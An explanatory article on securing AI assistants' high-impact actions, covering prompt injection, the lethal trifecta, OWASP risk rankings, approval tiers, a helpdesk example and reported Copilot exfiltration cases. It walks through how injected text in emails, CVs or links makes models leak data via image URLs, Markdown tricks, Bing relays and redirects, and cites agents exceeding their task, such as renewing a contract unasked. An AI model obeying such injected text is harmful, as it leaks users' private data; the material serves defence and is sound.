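# Controls on high-impact outputs and actions of AI assistants: links, credential requests, sensitive workflows and tool calls

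## How an assistant's output becomes an action

An AI assistant is an application in which a large language model answers a user and may operate other software for them. The model continues a text one fragment (a "token") at a time. The first chatbots built this way only displayed the text on a screen. Current assistants also read mail, search company files, change code and send messages. An assistant that takes many such steps by itself is usually called an agent.

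Most of what a model writes does little damage even when it is wrong. A small share can lead to high-impact actions, meaning those that can leak private data, move money, change who has access to an account, reach outsiders or do something hard to undo. The controls on these actions are mostly gates, which are checks outside the model that must pass before an application displays an output, fetches an address or runs a command. Where developers can place a gate depends on the route the text takes.

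### One request, step by step

The host application is the program on the user's screen, such as a chat window, a mail client or a code editor. It runs the model, displays what the model writes and forwards the model's requests to other software. When a user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email, the host application first assembles one long text for the model to continue. This text contains the standing instructions of the company that operates the assistant, the user's request and a description of every available tool.

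The model has no password and opens no network connection, so it can reach the mailbox only by writing a tool call, a structured request for other software to run a function (here, something like fetching the unread messages). The host application finds the request in the model's output and passes it to a tool server, a separate program that runs such functions. Many host applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools from different suppliers. The tool server logs in to the mail provider with credentials it received earlier, collects the messages and sends them back. The host application adds them to the model's input and runs the model again.

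Once the model has written the summary, the host application displays it. Displaying it can leak private data, because if the summary refers to an image, the application may fetch that image from an address that contains the data. Other applications act on a model's output directly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns about web pages that run scripts contained in the output, databases that execute queries the model wrote, automated workflows that run its commands, and servers that request any address it supplies.

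In all these cases, a system other than the model carries out the action on somebody's authority. The mail provider, for example, processes the request because the login is valid. Sometimes that authority is broader than the user's own. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of a tool that should read one user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to everyone's.

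### Prompt injection

One of the morning's emails may come from a stranger and contain a sentence meant for the assistant, such as a request to send the user's password-reset messages to another address. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a message, page or document so that the model follows their instructions. It is possible because the model reads untrusted content, which is anything that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouched for.

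In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, which the database executes. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing a visitor types can become part of the command.

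A language model has no such separation. Willison explains that everything the model reads is joined into one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the same point about the technology as a whole. Developers can train a model to put its operator's instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark which parts of the input are data, and run a detector on incoming text. These measures add a distinction that the underlying system lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's conclusion that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

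The attack needs no technical skill. The Record reports the agency's example of a recruitment system that reads CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model may treat the line as a command instead of as part of the document.

Willison thinks partial defences are not good enough. Some products advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends twenty differently worded messages has about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, and a good detector may catch a whole family of wordings at once. But an attacker can also learn from failures and send more emails at almost no cost.

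The term's meaning has shifted since 2022. Many people now use it for a user who talks a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, and OWASP's definition also covers a legitimate user's own input. For high-impact actions, the original case matters most, in which one person writes the instruction and the resulting action harms someone else's account.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone without the privilege manages to misuse. In the example, the assistant is the confused deputy because it can open the user's mailbox, and the stranger, who cannot, can write to the assistant.

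*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces OWASP's 2026 description of a workplace version. An attacker plants text in an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The company trusts these channels because they are its own, even though people with few privileges can write to them. An employee's assistant reads the text and uses the employee's credentials to copy out code repositories, dump a database or change a code editor's settings, none of which the attacker could have done directly.

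The NCSC would like security teams to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a form of code injection. Teams that think of it as code injection will look for a way to clean the input, while the confused deputy analogy directs their attention to the powers the model holds. However, the traditional fixes for a confused deputy do not carry over to language models, according to The Record. A programmer can make ordinary software check on whose behalf it is acting, but a model that cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading cannot reliably perform that check, so another component has to.

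### Errors without an attacker

A model can also produce a damaging output when nobody has tried to trick it. OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists hallucination (fluent text with no basis in fact) as a common trigger, and attributes it to badly written but innocent prompts or a poorly performing model.

An assistant's mistakes can now have wider effects. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, describes a hypothetical developer's assistant that files reports about anything broken in a codebase. The assistant invents a vulnerability and files a ticket of the highest severity, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the fault. The harm in this example is fairly mild, but if the assistant had write access to production systems, the same mistake could lead it to change or delete something real.

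This second cause of harm affects the choice of defence, because a detector for malicious text cannot catch a mistake that involves no such text. Giving the assistant a tool that cannot delete files prevents the deletion whether the cause is malicious text or a mistake.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's test for the risk of data theft is whether an assistant has what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can exploit this combination by placing instructions in the content that make the model collect private data and send it out in a message or request (exfiltration). Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

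The test is hard to pass. A mailbox alone supplies private data and untrusted content, since anybody can write to it, and permission to send mail adds external communication. Willison also describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that combined all three. It could read public issues, which an attacker can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. External communication is the hardest of the three to rule out, because loading an image or showing a link that the user might click is enough.

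Willison lists seventeen reports of this kind of attack against products in use between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found the weaknesses, and the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. The fixes usually stopped a model under an attacker's influence from sending anything to the attacker, but did not make the model immune to the attacker's instructions.

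That kind of fix works when one company controls the whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and the combined tools can have all three properties even if each supplier was careful. Willison sees no remedy for these users except to avoid combining the three properties at all.

The trifecta leaves out harms other than data leaks, however. An assistant that cannot send data out may still delete a folder on a stranger's instruction, and one with no access to private data may still place an order. Willison quotes a broader rule from a paper on design patterns for agents: an agent should be designed so that untrusted input it has taken in cannot trigger any consequential action. This rule covers deletions and payments as well as leaks, but it is much harder to follow, since most of what people want these assistants for involves reading untrusted input.

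### Instructions and controls

Operators often try to prevent these outcomes by telling the model what to avoid, for example with a standing instruction such as "never ask for passwords". Such instructions are easy to add and reduce bad outputs, including those caused by ordinary error. But the model receives them as text in the same sequence as the attacker's text, and it follows them only probabilistically. An attacker who gets the model to disregard its instructions can therefore bypass this safeguard as well.

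A control outside the model can block an action even after an injected message has persuaded the model to request it. If the tool server's login permits only reading mail, the mail provider will refuse a request to send a message, even if the host application forwards it, because the provider's decision depends on the login and not on the model's text. Red Hat's *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions* states that the model can propose actions, but only the surrounding software can authorize, constrain or block them. OWASP asks for the same arrangement, which it calls complete mediation, where the receiving system checks every request against its security policy and never relies on the model to decide what is allowed.

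Controls outside the model vary in reliability. To enforce the rule about passwords, a host application could scan each reply and withhold any that requests a password. The scan runs regardless of what the model has read, which is an improvement over relying on the model to follow the rule, but it might miss an unusual phrasing. A read-only login, by contrast, prevents changes however a request is worded. Red Hat similarly observes that the guardrails around a model become brittle when it has broad, permanent credentials.

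Standing instructions are also a poor place to keep secrets. In its 2026 list, as Invicti quotes it, OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover all the hidden text an application feeds to its model, including its tool descriptions. An attacker who has read the rules in that text can tailor attacks to them.

### Excessive agency and the OWASP ranking

OWASP calls the underlying design fault excessive agency, and its 2025 entry traces it to three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs, as when a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that other systems allow the tool more access than it needs. For example, a tool that only has to read a database may log in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. Excessive autonomy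 means that a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

The OWASP entry applies all three to an assistant that summarises email and follows a malicious message telling it to search the inbox and forward what it finds. A tool with no sending function, a read-only login, or a rule that the user reviews each draft and presses "send" would have stopped the theft on its own, even though the model would be just as susceptible to the message. OWASP also mentions logging and limits on the rate of sending, but only as ways to reduce the damage.

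In early August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Only unbounded consumption, the risk of excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, rose more places, from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before another system uses it, fell from fifth to tenth. Prompt injection stayed first, and the disclosure of sensitive information stayed second.

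Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For this one, according to Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. A change of rank between the two editions can therefore reflect a change in the world, in opinion or in the method. The rise of excessive agency is one of the better-supported results because the vote and the incidents agree.

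Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a defense effect, in which teams fight injection hard and so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible, and it fits the record of vendors quickly closing the holes that researchers showed them. But the count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if the databases filed an injection under the leak that it caused. Invicti goes further and reads the low count as a sign that the defences are working, but the count doesn't establish that either.

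Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. This was the widest gap of this kind on the list, and misinformation ended up seventh. OWASP comments that a confident wrong answer becomes a wrong action once it drives a tool call. If the incident data are roughly right, practitioners worry too little about plain error compared with attacks.

Improper output handling is still a risk, although it has dropped to tenth place. Invicti reports that the entry now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output, the same channel through which an image can leak data. Invicti attributes the drop to the risks above it becoming more urgent.

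OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to design the system on the assumption that the boundary around the model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the measures that Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP project, draws from this advice: read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, software that enforces policy between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Wilson also works for a security company, and Constantin suggests reading him with both roles in mind. The NCSC, which has no commercial interest, starts from the same premise and goes further. According to *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* in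 Infosecurity Magazine, it advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack and, where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, considering whether it should use a language model at all.

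## Deciding which actions need a control

Developers who assume that a model will sometimes request the wrong action have to decide which requests other software should run immediately and which it should limit, hold for approval or refuse. Requiring approval for every action is impractical because an assistant that asks before each search saves little time.

A list of actions that need approval is a reasonable start. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require explicit approval before an agent sends external email, deletes data, changes permissions, executes code, or makes financial or irreversible changes. But under this list, emailing a thank-you note to a customer needs the same approval as emailing a customer database to a stranger. To tell such cases apart, developers need to know what makes an action dangerous.

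### Criteria for high-impact actions

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority divides impact and likelihood into more specific factors, such as access to sensitive data. Six criteria cover most of what these and other publications propose.

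Reversibility matters because a mistake that someone can undo wastes little more than the time it takes to undo it. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings with one that sends email to outsiders. The organiser can move a meeting, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. Reversibility also depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The questions for security teams in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore cover both irreversible outcomes and those that would be difficult to detect afterwards.

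An action that reaches outside the organisation is usually harder to repair than one that stays inside, because the repair depends on people outside the organisation cooperating. IMDA treats access to external systems as increasing both the impact of a failure, since data sent to another company can leak from there, and its likelihood, since outside systems can supply injected instructions.

An action that only reads data may still need a control if the data is sensitive. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one by itself. But the private data is already in the model's input and may still leak another way, such as through a link.

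Authority means the permissions under which an action runs. The six agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A workflow that runs unattended can also have more access than the person who created it. According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, the documentation for a business assistant, an action started by a user runs with that user's credentials, while a scheduled workflow uses a service-level credential and can reach anything that credential permits, regardless of who created the workflow.

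The size of the possible loss determines whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose an assistant gets one refund in 200 wrong. For refunds of €40, errors cost an average of 20 cents per refund. An employee who earns €30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each approval costs 25 cents, so checking loses money even if the employee catches every error. For refunds of €2,000, errors cost an average of €10 per refund, and the same check is well worth making. The company also has to limit the total refunded without approval, because a hundred wrong refunds of €40 cost as much as two of €2,000. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

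An error rate of one in 200 measures accidental failures, so it is no longer a reliable estimate of risk once the session contains untrusted content. An attacker who finds wording that works may be able to make the assistant fail every time, and will aim for the most valuable case. Whether an action needs a control therefore depends partly on what the model has already read. A refund that was safe to automate earlier in a session may need approval after the model has read untrusted content.

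### Why the tool's name is not enough

Many controls are based on the tool's name because it is easy to check. But a single email tool can send an employee their own notes, send a customer a standard reply, or send an unknown address a spreadsheet of every customer. The risk depends on the recipient and the attachment, so a control has to check them. MCP's read-only and destructive labels have the same limitation, since they describe a tool rather than a particular call.

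Sometimes even the full details of a call don't show whether it needs a control. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. The supplier may be on the approved list and the price within the payment limit, so a check of the tool, the recipient and the amount would pass. But the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask a manager. To catch this case, a gate needs access to the task the agent was given.

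Classifications also go out of date. An update may add a write function to a read-only connector, and OpenAI recommends blocking the new function until its owner has reviewed it. Developers should also review tools in combination, since tools that are safe separately may together complete Willison's lethal trifecta.

### Five treatments

Developers can give an action one of five treatments, which run from the most permissive to the strictest:

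1. The tool call runs freely, and the software only records it.
2. The call runs within fixed limits, such as a maximum amount or an allow-list of recipients.
3. The user sees the specific action and approves or refuses it.
4. The user gives fresh proof of identity (step-up authentication), or a second person has to agree.
5. The assistant does not have the capability.

Stricter controls do not always protect better. A fixed limit works the same way on every request, while a person tired from reviewing many requests may approve anything. It often makes sense to combine fixed limits with human approval, for example by allowing small payments automatically, requiring approval for larger ones, and setting a maximum that no approval can override.

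The six agencies suggest a different middle step, in which several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high stakes, they would add a human. Several agents may catch one agent's ordinary mistake, but they are weaker protection against prompt injection, because a message that fools one model may fool the others that read it. OpenAI accepts a second model's review as a reason to escalate a case, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

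Asking the user for approval also requires someone to be there to answer, and no one is present when a scheduled workflow runs at night. AWS offers a queue in which such a workflow can pause until a person approves the next step, but each workflow's creator decides whether to use it. Without the queue, the available protections are setting fixed limits on the workflow's actions or removing actions from it.

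The agencies insist that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and never the agent, which an injected message could mislead. IMDA would let users add their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a chosen amount. Letting users relax a control is riskier. In Amazon Quick's desktop version, users can set a tool to ask each time, or give it full access so that it runs without confirmation.

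Removing a tool often limits an assistant less than expected. IMDA points out that a coding assistant may not need web search if it already has up-to-date documentation. The six agencies go much further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But they also give detailed instructions for approving high-stakes actions, which organisations would not need if they followed this advice.

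### Where published schemes disagree

Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of the OWASP document, contains sample code that assigns tools one of four risk levels by name. Searching documents and reading files are low risk, writing a file is medium, sending email and running code are high, and deleting from a database and transferring funds are critical. Any tool missing from the list counts as high, which is a sensible default. The code is meant to run low-risk actions automatically and hold medium, high and critical actions alike for a person to review.

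However, the sample code compares the names of the levels as text, and "critical" and "high" come before "low" alphabetically. With the default setting, the program would therefore automatically approve a transfer of funds and any tool it did not recognise, and hold only medium-risk actions such as writing a file. Giving the levels numbers would fix the error. A developer could find it in a minute by requesting a transfer and checking whether the gate stops it.

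The GitHub user lidiiafedynchuk wanted the cheat sheet to offer more than a list of names and proposed, in *AI_Agent_Security_Cheat_Sheet*, a new section on high-impact actions. An action's risk would depend on its irreversibility, data sensitivity, the privilege required and contact with external systems, among other things. A high-risk action would need at least one of four safeguards: the user's confirmation, step-up authentication, manual review or validation by an independent service.

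Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to a whole session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an inbox theft like the one in OWASP's example. Developers can prevent the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because [B] includes sensitive systems and [C] includes changes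 such as deletions and payments.

For Amazon Quick, AWS says the risk arises when the assistant can both read content from outside the organisation's trust boundary and take a consequential action. AWS does not treat access to private data as a separate condition.

Meta and AWS would therefore judge some agents differently. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the web, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses. Meta considers this combination, [AC], acceptable if the browser runs in isolation, with no logged-in accounts and little private information. The assistant meets both conditions in AWS's model. An attacker who took it over could steal little from its user, but could make it submit spam to other people's websites. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against spam, so the companies disagree partly about whether to count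 harm to people other than the user.

Meta's rule is also more lenient than the six agencies are about agents that read only trusted material. In another of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent with the combination [BC] can change production systems with little human intervention because developers filter out text by untrusted authors. The agencies want human approval before system resets or the deletion of critical records, whatever the agent has read. Their position is better founded for these actions, since an agent can delete the wrong records even when no attacker is involved. Meta says that following its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes.

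The schemes disagree most clearly about read-only access. OWASP rates read operations and safe queries as low risk. Meta counts access to private data as one of its three properties even if the agent cannot change the data, and OpenAI warns that disclosure cannot always be undone. AWS lists web searches among the actions with effects outside the service, because the search terms send part of the conversation to another company. The schemes differ partly because "read-only" describes the effect on the system that holds the data, not where the data goes next. A search of internal files can run freely if the session has no way to send the results out. A web search also transmits data, so it needs at least a limit on what the query may contain.

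AWS is less strict about files, and places those that an organisation's own users upload in chat inside the trust boundary. This seems too lenient, because a trustworthy recruiter may upload a CV that contains a hidden instruction, as in the NCSC's example.

### A helpdesk assistant

Consider an online shop whose helpdesk employees use an assistant that can search tickets, read mail, show links, send mail, reset customers' passwords and issue refunds. An employee opens a new session and asks for help with an order. The shop could assign treatments as follows, with amounts that are only illustrative:

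| Action | Treatment in a new session | Reason | After the assistant reads an outsider's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tickets | Run freely under the employee's own login | The search changes nothing and stays inside the company | Limit the search to the order the employee has open |
| Read mail | Run within limits: the helpdesk mailbox only | Mail contains private data and brings in untrusted content | Limit reading to the current conversation |
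| Show links | Run within limits: only links to the shop's own help pages | An address can carry private data to whoever runs the site | Keep the limit, and let the shop's software supply the whole address |
| Send mail | Run within limits: standard replies to the address on the order; ask the employee about anything else | Nobody can reliably recall a message | Ask the employee about every message, and show the recipient, text and attachments |
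| Reset a password | Demand fresh proof of identity from the customer | Whoever completes the reset controls the account | Remove the capability; the employee starts any reset outside the assistant |
| Issue a refund | Run within limits: up to €50 to the original card; ask the employee up to €500; require a second person above that | Money is hard to recover, and the loss grows with the amount | Ask the employee about every refund, and keep the second person above €500 |

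After reading the email, the assistant can still issue refunds but can no longer reset passwords, because a fraudulent reset could do more harm. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, an attacker cannot redirect the money to their own card. A password reset, however, can give an attacker control of the whole account, and an attacker's email asking for one may look exactly like a customer's. The employee can start a genuine reset elsewhere in about a minute, so the shop loses little by not letting the assistant do it.

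Customers write the tickets, so even a ticket search, which looks like the safest of the six actions, may bring in an outsider's text just as an email would. The stricter treatments should then apply. In real sessions this will happen early, often with the first search, so the last column will probably apply to most of the work. The shop could delay the change by having searches return only fields that its own software fills in, such as the order number and delivery status.

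Starting a new session restores the original treatments only if the old text is gone. AWS counts an assistant's memory of past conversations among the sources of content that need review, because it can influence the assistant's later actions. If the helpdesk assistant stores a summary of the stranger's email, the summary can carry the stranger's instructions into the next session.

The shop's software also has to check the rules at every tool call. The six agencies describe a similar support assistant that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on the permission decisions made then. An attacker compromised a third-party scheduling component, used the assistant to reach account-management functions, and moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

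### Are fixed tiers too coarse?

One objection to such risk levels is that no fixed level for a tool can be right. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. An agent can appropriately use it when a user asks to refund the person who paid them last week, but using it is theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule must either permit the tool and expose the second user to theft, or forbid it and block the first user's refund. Asking the user to approve each payment avoids this choice but relies on them to catch every bad one.

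Their alternative, developed at Google, is to write new rules for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request and the tools' documentation into a policy. This model is given no emails or web pages, so an attacker's text cannot influence the policy. Other software checks every tool call against the policy. For the refund, the agent must first list the user's transactions, and may then send money only if the recipient and the amount both appear among last week's payments.

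Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent completely, and checked whether any version of each attack would still get through. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did. The agents' success rate stayed within a few percentage points of their rate without any policy. Rules that depend on context can therefore be much tighter than a list of permitted tools without making an agent much less useful, although they still allowed 15–38% of the attacks on the longer tasks.

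A task-specific policy also cannot replace the judgement about impact. If a user asks an agent to delete a repository and names the wrong one, the deletion matches the request and the policy allows it. Tiffany and colleagues write that the need for confirmation depends on how irreversible the action is and how much risk the user tolerates, neither of which can be determined from the request. They suggest adding a separate confirmation rule after their own check.

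*SafeHarness* (2026) combines fixed scores with context. A rule engine scores each tool call from 0 to 1 based on the tool, its arguments and the files it would touch. Deleting a whole database, for instance, scores 0.95. The system runs low-scoring calls, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends only the middle group to a second model that considers the agent's recent reasoning. This saves time, but a low-scoring web search would run without further review even if the agent had just read a confidential file.

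For the helpdesk, the shop could use its table as the minimum and allow context-based rules to tighten those controls but never loosen them. With provenance tracking, which records the source of each value, the software could refuse a refund if the order number came from a stranger's email instead of from the employee. The employee would still have to approve any refund that passed this check, because the order number can be right even when the reason for the refund is false.

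## Links and images that can carry private data out

In the helpdesk example, the assistant may show only links to the shop's own help pages. Even a link that looks harmless can leak private information, because opening it sends the address to the website, and whoever writes the address can put private information in it.

### How an address carries data

The domain in a web address (URL) determines which server receives the request. The path comes after it and usually names a page or file on that server. An optional query follows a question mark and supplies values to the server's software. For example, a search for red shoes might use an address ending in `/search?q=red+shoes`. The server receives all of this text, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log it.

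To steal data this way, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the model add private data, such as a document's title, to a web address on the attacker's server. When any program requests that address, the server logs the title. The server can reply with an ordinary picture or an error message, since the attacker only needs the request. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker's server decrypts it.

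### Automatic loading, previews and clicks

The data leaks only when a program or a person requests the address. Programs often do this automatically. The browser loads an image as soon as the host application displays it, and an agent with a browsing tool can fetch an address itself. Security researchers call these attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click anything.

Chat applications can also leak data automatically through link previews, which developers call "unfurling". When a message contains a link, services such as Slack and Telegram can fetch the page and show its title and a picture below the message. Willison (2024) warned that an attacker could make a chatbot post a link containing private data, and that the preview would leak the data even if nobody clicked the link. The security company PromptArmor describes the same weakness in agents that people use through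 messaging apps, and reports that one of them, OpenClaw, exposes its Telegram users by default. An assistant's developer may block images in their own product and still leak data this way, because the chat service makes the request.

If nothing loads the address automatically, the attacker needs the user to click. A link can read "full report" while the address behind it contains part of an email, so a user who clicks has not knowingly agreed to send that text. The same link could also lead to a fake sign-in page.

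### Reported leaks from 2023 to 2026

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the zero-click leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. In his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time and showed little interest in fixing the problem. Microsoft fixed its Bing Chat assistant in May 2023 with a content security policy, a website's list of the places from which the browser may load images and other material.

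OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December 2023 but did not explain how the check decided that an address was safe. Rehberger found ways around it and presented some at Black Hat Europe in 2024. He also found that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps did not have the check. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025.

The best-documented later cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how the research group Aim Labs could extract data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. Willison considered EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already known from a dozen products. Copilot lacked a filter that recognised every way of writing an address. According to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, EchoLeak used reference-style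 Markdown, which places the address apart from its link or image. A filter that looks only for the usual notation can miss it. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time Ravia's account appeared.

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, started with a single click on a link to Microsoft's own website. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) traces it to three faults, and the attack needed all of them:

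1. The link contained text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot followed this text as an instruction. It searched the victim's mailbox and wrote the title of an email into the address of an image.
2. Copilot had a filter that turned such images into harmless text, but the filter ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image.
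3. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it from Microsoft's own servers, where the browser's policy has no effect. Bing therefore passed the title on to the attacker.

A leaked email subject line can expose a login code, because many services put the code there. Microsoft patched the chain and rated it critical. The Next Web notes that it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which reflects the required click. Varonis advises developers to clean the output as the application displays it, and to treat any permitted domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for data to leave.

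Varonis also found two leaks in the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft learned of the first, Reprompt, in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reported the second in August 2026. This leak also took a single click, and it combined a malicious link with text planted in the assistant's lasting memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

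*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on, from the same team, which now belongs to the security company Cato Networks. In each case, the attacker sends an email that the employee never opens. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the instructions inside, with access to whatever the employee is allowed to read.

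One of the leaks also used Bing as a relay, but it required no click. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by mid-June, before Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the patch evidently left some path through Bing open. Microsoft closed that path on 15 November.

*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Copilot could also leak private data through files rather than the chat window. Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address with the data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in tests they requested the address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Microsoft needed either to check addresses in the files Copilot created or to limit where the background service could connect. It fixed the flaw on 11 November.

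The remaining leak Cato found was in Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Microsoft states in its documentation that this environment has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server, so the right control existed but did not work. Microsoft fixed it on 17 September.

Cato knew of no customers harmed by any of the three leaks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and has a reason to say so, but the record supports them. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions blocked none of the three leaks, and the Bing relay worked twice in one year. Cato's team also used AI agents to generate tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt,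 and attackers can do the same.

### Blocking images and previews

The simplest control is for the host application not to display images from outside sources. It can instead show a placeholder or the image's description, or display only images from its own storage. This stops the browser from requesting images from outside servers, but users lose useful pictures such as maps and product photos. The application has to apply the rule before any part of an answer appears on screen, as SearchLeak showed, and also has to apply it to files the assistant creates. The rule doesn't block ordinary links, which users can still click.

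The browser enforces a content security policy, so the policy works however the model writes an image's address. It would block an image from a domain that is not permitted, even if unusual notation had got the address past a text filter. Its main weakness is that any permitted domain could relay the data to an attacker. A company can reduce this risk by permitting only a narrow address that serves stored images, instead of a whole domain with many functions, like Bing's. The policy does not affect requests that a server makes, and it does not normally stop a user from following a link to another site.

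Developers can turn off link previews for an assistant's messages. Slack, for example, lets an application post a message with `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` switched off, which Willison, citing Rehberger, recommended as a protection. Users lose only a small picture and a headline. But the settings apply only to that message, so a colleague who copies the link into a new one may still trigger the preview. Other chat services have their own settings and defaults, so PromptArmor offers a test for each pairing of agent and messaging app.

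### Lists of trusted domains

A broader approach is to check every link and image address against an allow-list of trusted domains. This works well for an assistant with a narrow job, such as the helpdesk, whose list has one entry. If the shop's own software supplies the whole address, the model cannot put private data in it.

An assistant that browses the web for people needs a much longer list of trusted domains, which makes redirects a problem. A redirect is a server reply that sends the browser to a different address, usually automatically. Many legitimate websites will redirect a visitor to any destination specified in the link. An attacker can therefore write a link that starts with a trusted domain and specifies their own server as the destination. A check that looks only at the first domain will let the request through.

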